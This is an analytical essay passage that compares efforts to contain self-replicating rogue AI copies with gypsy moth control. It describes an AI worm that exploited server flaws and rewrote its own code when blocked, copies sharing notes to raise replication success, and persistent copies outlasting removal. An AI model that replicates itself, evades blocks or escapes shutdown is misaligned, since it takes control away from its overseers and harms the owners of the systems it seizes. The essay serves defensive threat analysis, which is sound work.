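A male moth can't learn that a scent lure is false, and crews have used the same scent for decades. Identical AI copies might also be predictable. They share the same weights and probably many of the same behaviors, so a filter that detects one copy may detect them all, as with the Code Red worm.

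But AI copies with the same weights can behave differently on different machines. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on three machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model's training ended. Using published advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Repairing a flaw stops a traditional worm that depends on it, but an AI worm may find another. Guan and colleagues' worm also rewrote its own code several times when something blocked it, so they placed the safeguards that contained it outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't change them.

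Copies can also pass on what they learn. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic gave successive runs of Qwen3.5-9B the notes left by earlier ones, and the success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation. The weights didn't change, so this is more like handing down notes than biological evolution, but it could still raise *b* faster than defenders expected.

Removal could leave behind the copies that are hardest to find. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sites last 5 days on average and the other 100 last 20 days, and that new copies inherit whatever makes some last longer. With *b* = 0.1, the average lifetime is 6.5 days, so the program appears to be well within the safe limit. The total falls to about 490 after 30 days, but by day 60 it has risen to about 2,000, almost all of the longer-lasting kind.

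A falling count would therefore be weak evidence of success. Defenders would need to estimate how long the most persistent copies survive, perhaps by planting test installations and counting how many their searches miss. Moth crews have an easier job because a colony that escapes this year's traps doesn't teach its offspring to escape next year's.

Better models could also come from outside the population. The jump from 6 to 81 percent in Air and colleagues' tests came from Anthropic's new model releases, not from copies learning from experience. If someone released a more capable model that fit on the same machines, defenders could face a new population with a higher *b*. Newer models can help defenders too, and it isn't clear which side would gain more.

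### Whether delay has value

Slowing the moth's spread is useful because the damage it does is roughly proportional to the area it occupies. Slowing an AI population would be useful for the same reason if the population mostly stole computing power, sent spam or flooded websites with traffic, since its harm would depend on how much hardware it controlled.

The number of sites would be a poor measure of that hardware. Anthropic estimated that two million household devices would provide about as much computing power for AI as 40 H100s, a type of data-center GPU. Renting 40 H100s would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Two million infected devices could still do a lot of damage in other ways, but a population on a few dozen good servers might have as much capacity to reason. Defenders should probably give priority to GPU servers even if most infected machines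 are television boxes.

The case for containment is much weaker if one copy can do the worst damage. A single capable copy might disable a hospital's systems, for example, and holding the total at 1,000 copies wouldn't prevent that. Containment could help more with harms that depend on scale. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of one such harm, that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner.

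Even so, having fewer copies could lower the chance of disaster. Suppose each copy has a one in ten million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, another invented figure. If defenders hold the population at 1,000, the risk is about 3.6 percent in the first year, and halving the population roughly halves that risk. Over 20 years at 1,000 copies, the risk rises to about 52 percent. Containment would make sense as a way to gain time for eradication, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

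A government can reasonably plan just to delay the moth's arrival in Missouri by ten years. The largest difference with an AI catastrophe is that delay helps mainly if defenders use the time to reduce the danger, by securing computers, finding the source of the copies and improving detection. If they only kept paying for removals, the worst risk would remain.

### Proposals for countering rogue AI

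*personality self replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that might reproduce a "personality" without necessarily copying the underlying model, and explicitly compares them with ecology. One commenter expects them to be "very r-selected", a biological term for breeding fast and investing little in each offspring. The commenter predicts that once a niche could support a few, they would fill it and similar niches almost immediately. A reply suggests that slower-breeding kinds might come later.

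If the commenter is right, defenders would do better to shrink the niche beforehand than to remove colonies as they appear. Anthropic likewise called for stronger security on the systems that agents could spread to. Stronger security would also help against ordinary hackers, so it is worth having even if no AI population ever appears. The argument still holds against the skeptics' objections, including the view in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) that the threat is less novel than it seems.

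Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, the group behind Air and colleagues' replication experiments, told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments support the more limited claim that an AI can copy itself to weakly defended GPU servers. They didn't test whether the copies could survive a sustained effort to remove them.

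AI companies have nevertheless relaxed their formal rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release. Companies may still test for it, and the skills involved overlap with hacking skills, which they test separately. But a rule that applies before release is one of the few measures that don't depend on finding copies afterwards.

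If prevention and removal both failed, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, examined three that a country might in principle carry out alone and quickly:

- setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area
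- shutting down the global internet
- deploying specialized AI against the rogue AI

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that none of the three is a reliable solution. The measures could cause catastrophic side effects and even provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible without devastating the economy.

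These options suit a strategy of slowing even less than one of eradication, because slowing requires repeated treatment. A moth program can spend $11.3 million every year because treatment leaves the rest of the forest usable, but a country can't shut down the internet every year to remove new colonies. Disconnecting one infected network or pausing service to a group of GPU servers might be more practical. These measures would be closer to treating a colony, and defenders could repeat them.

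Governments would first have to agree on what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. The moth program can treat a colony without knowing who brought it there. A government that suspects another country may hesitate to share what it knows, or may retaliate, while the number of copies of the AI grows past what defenders can remove.
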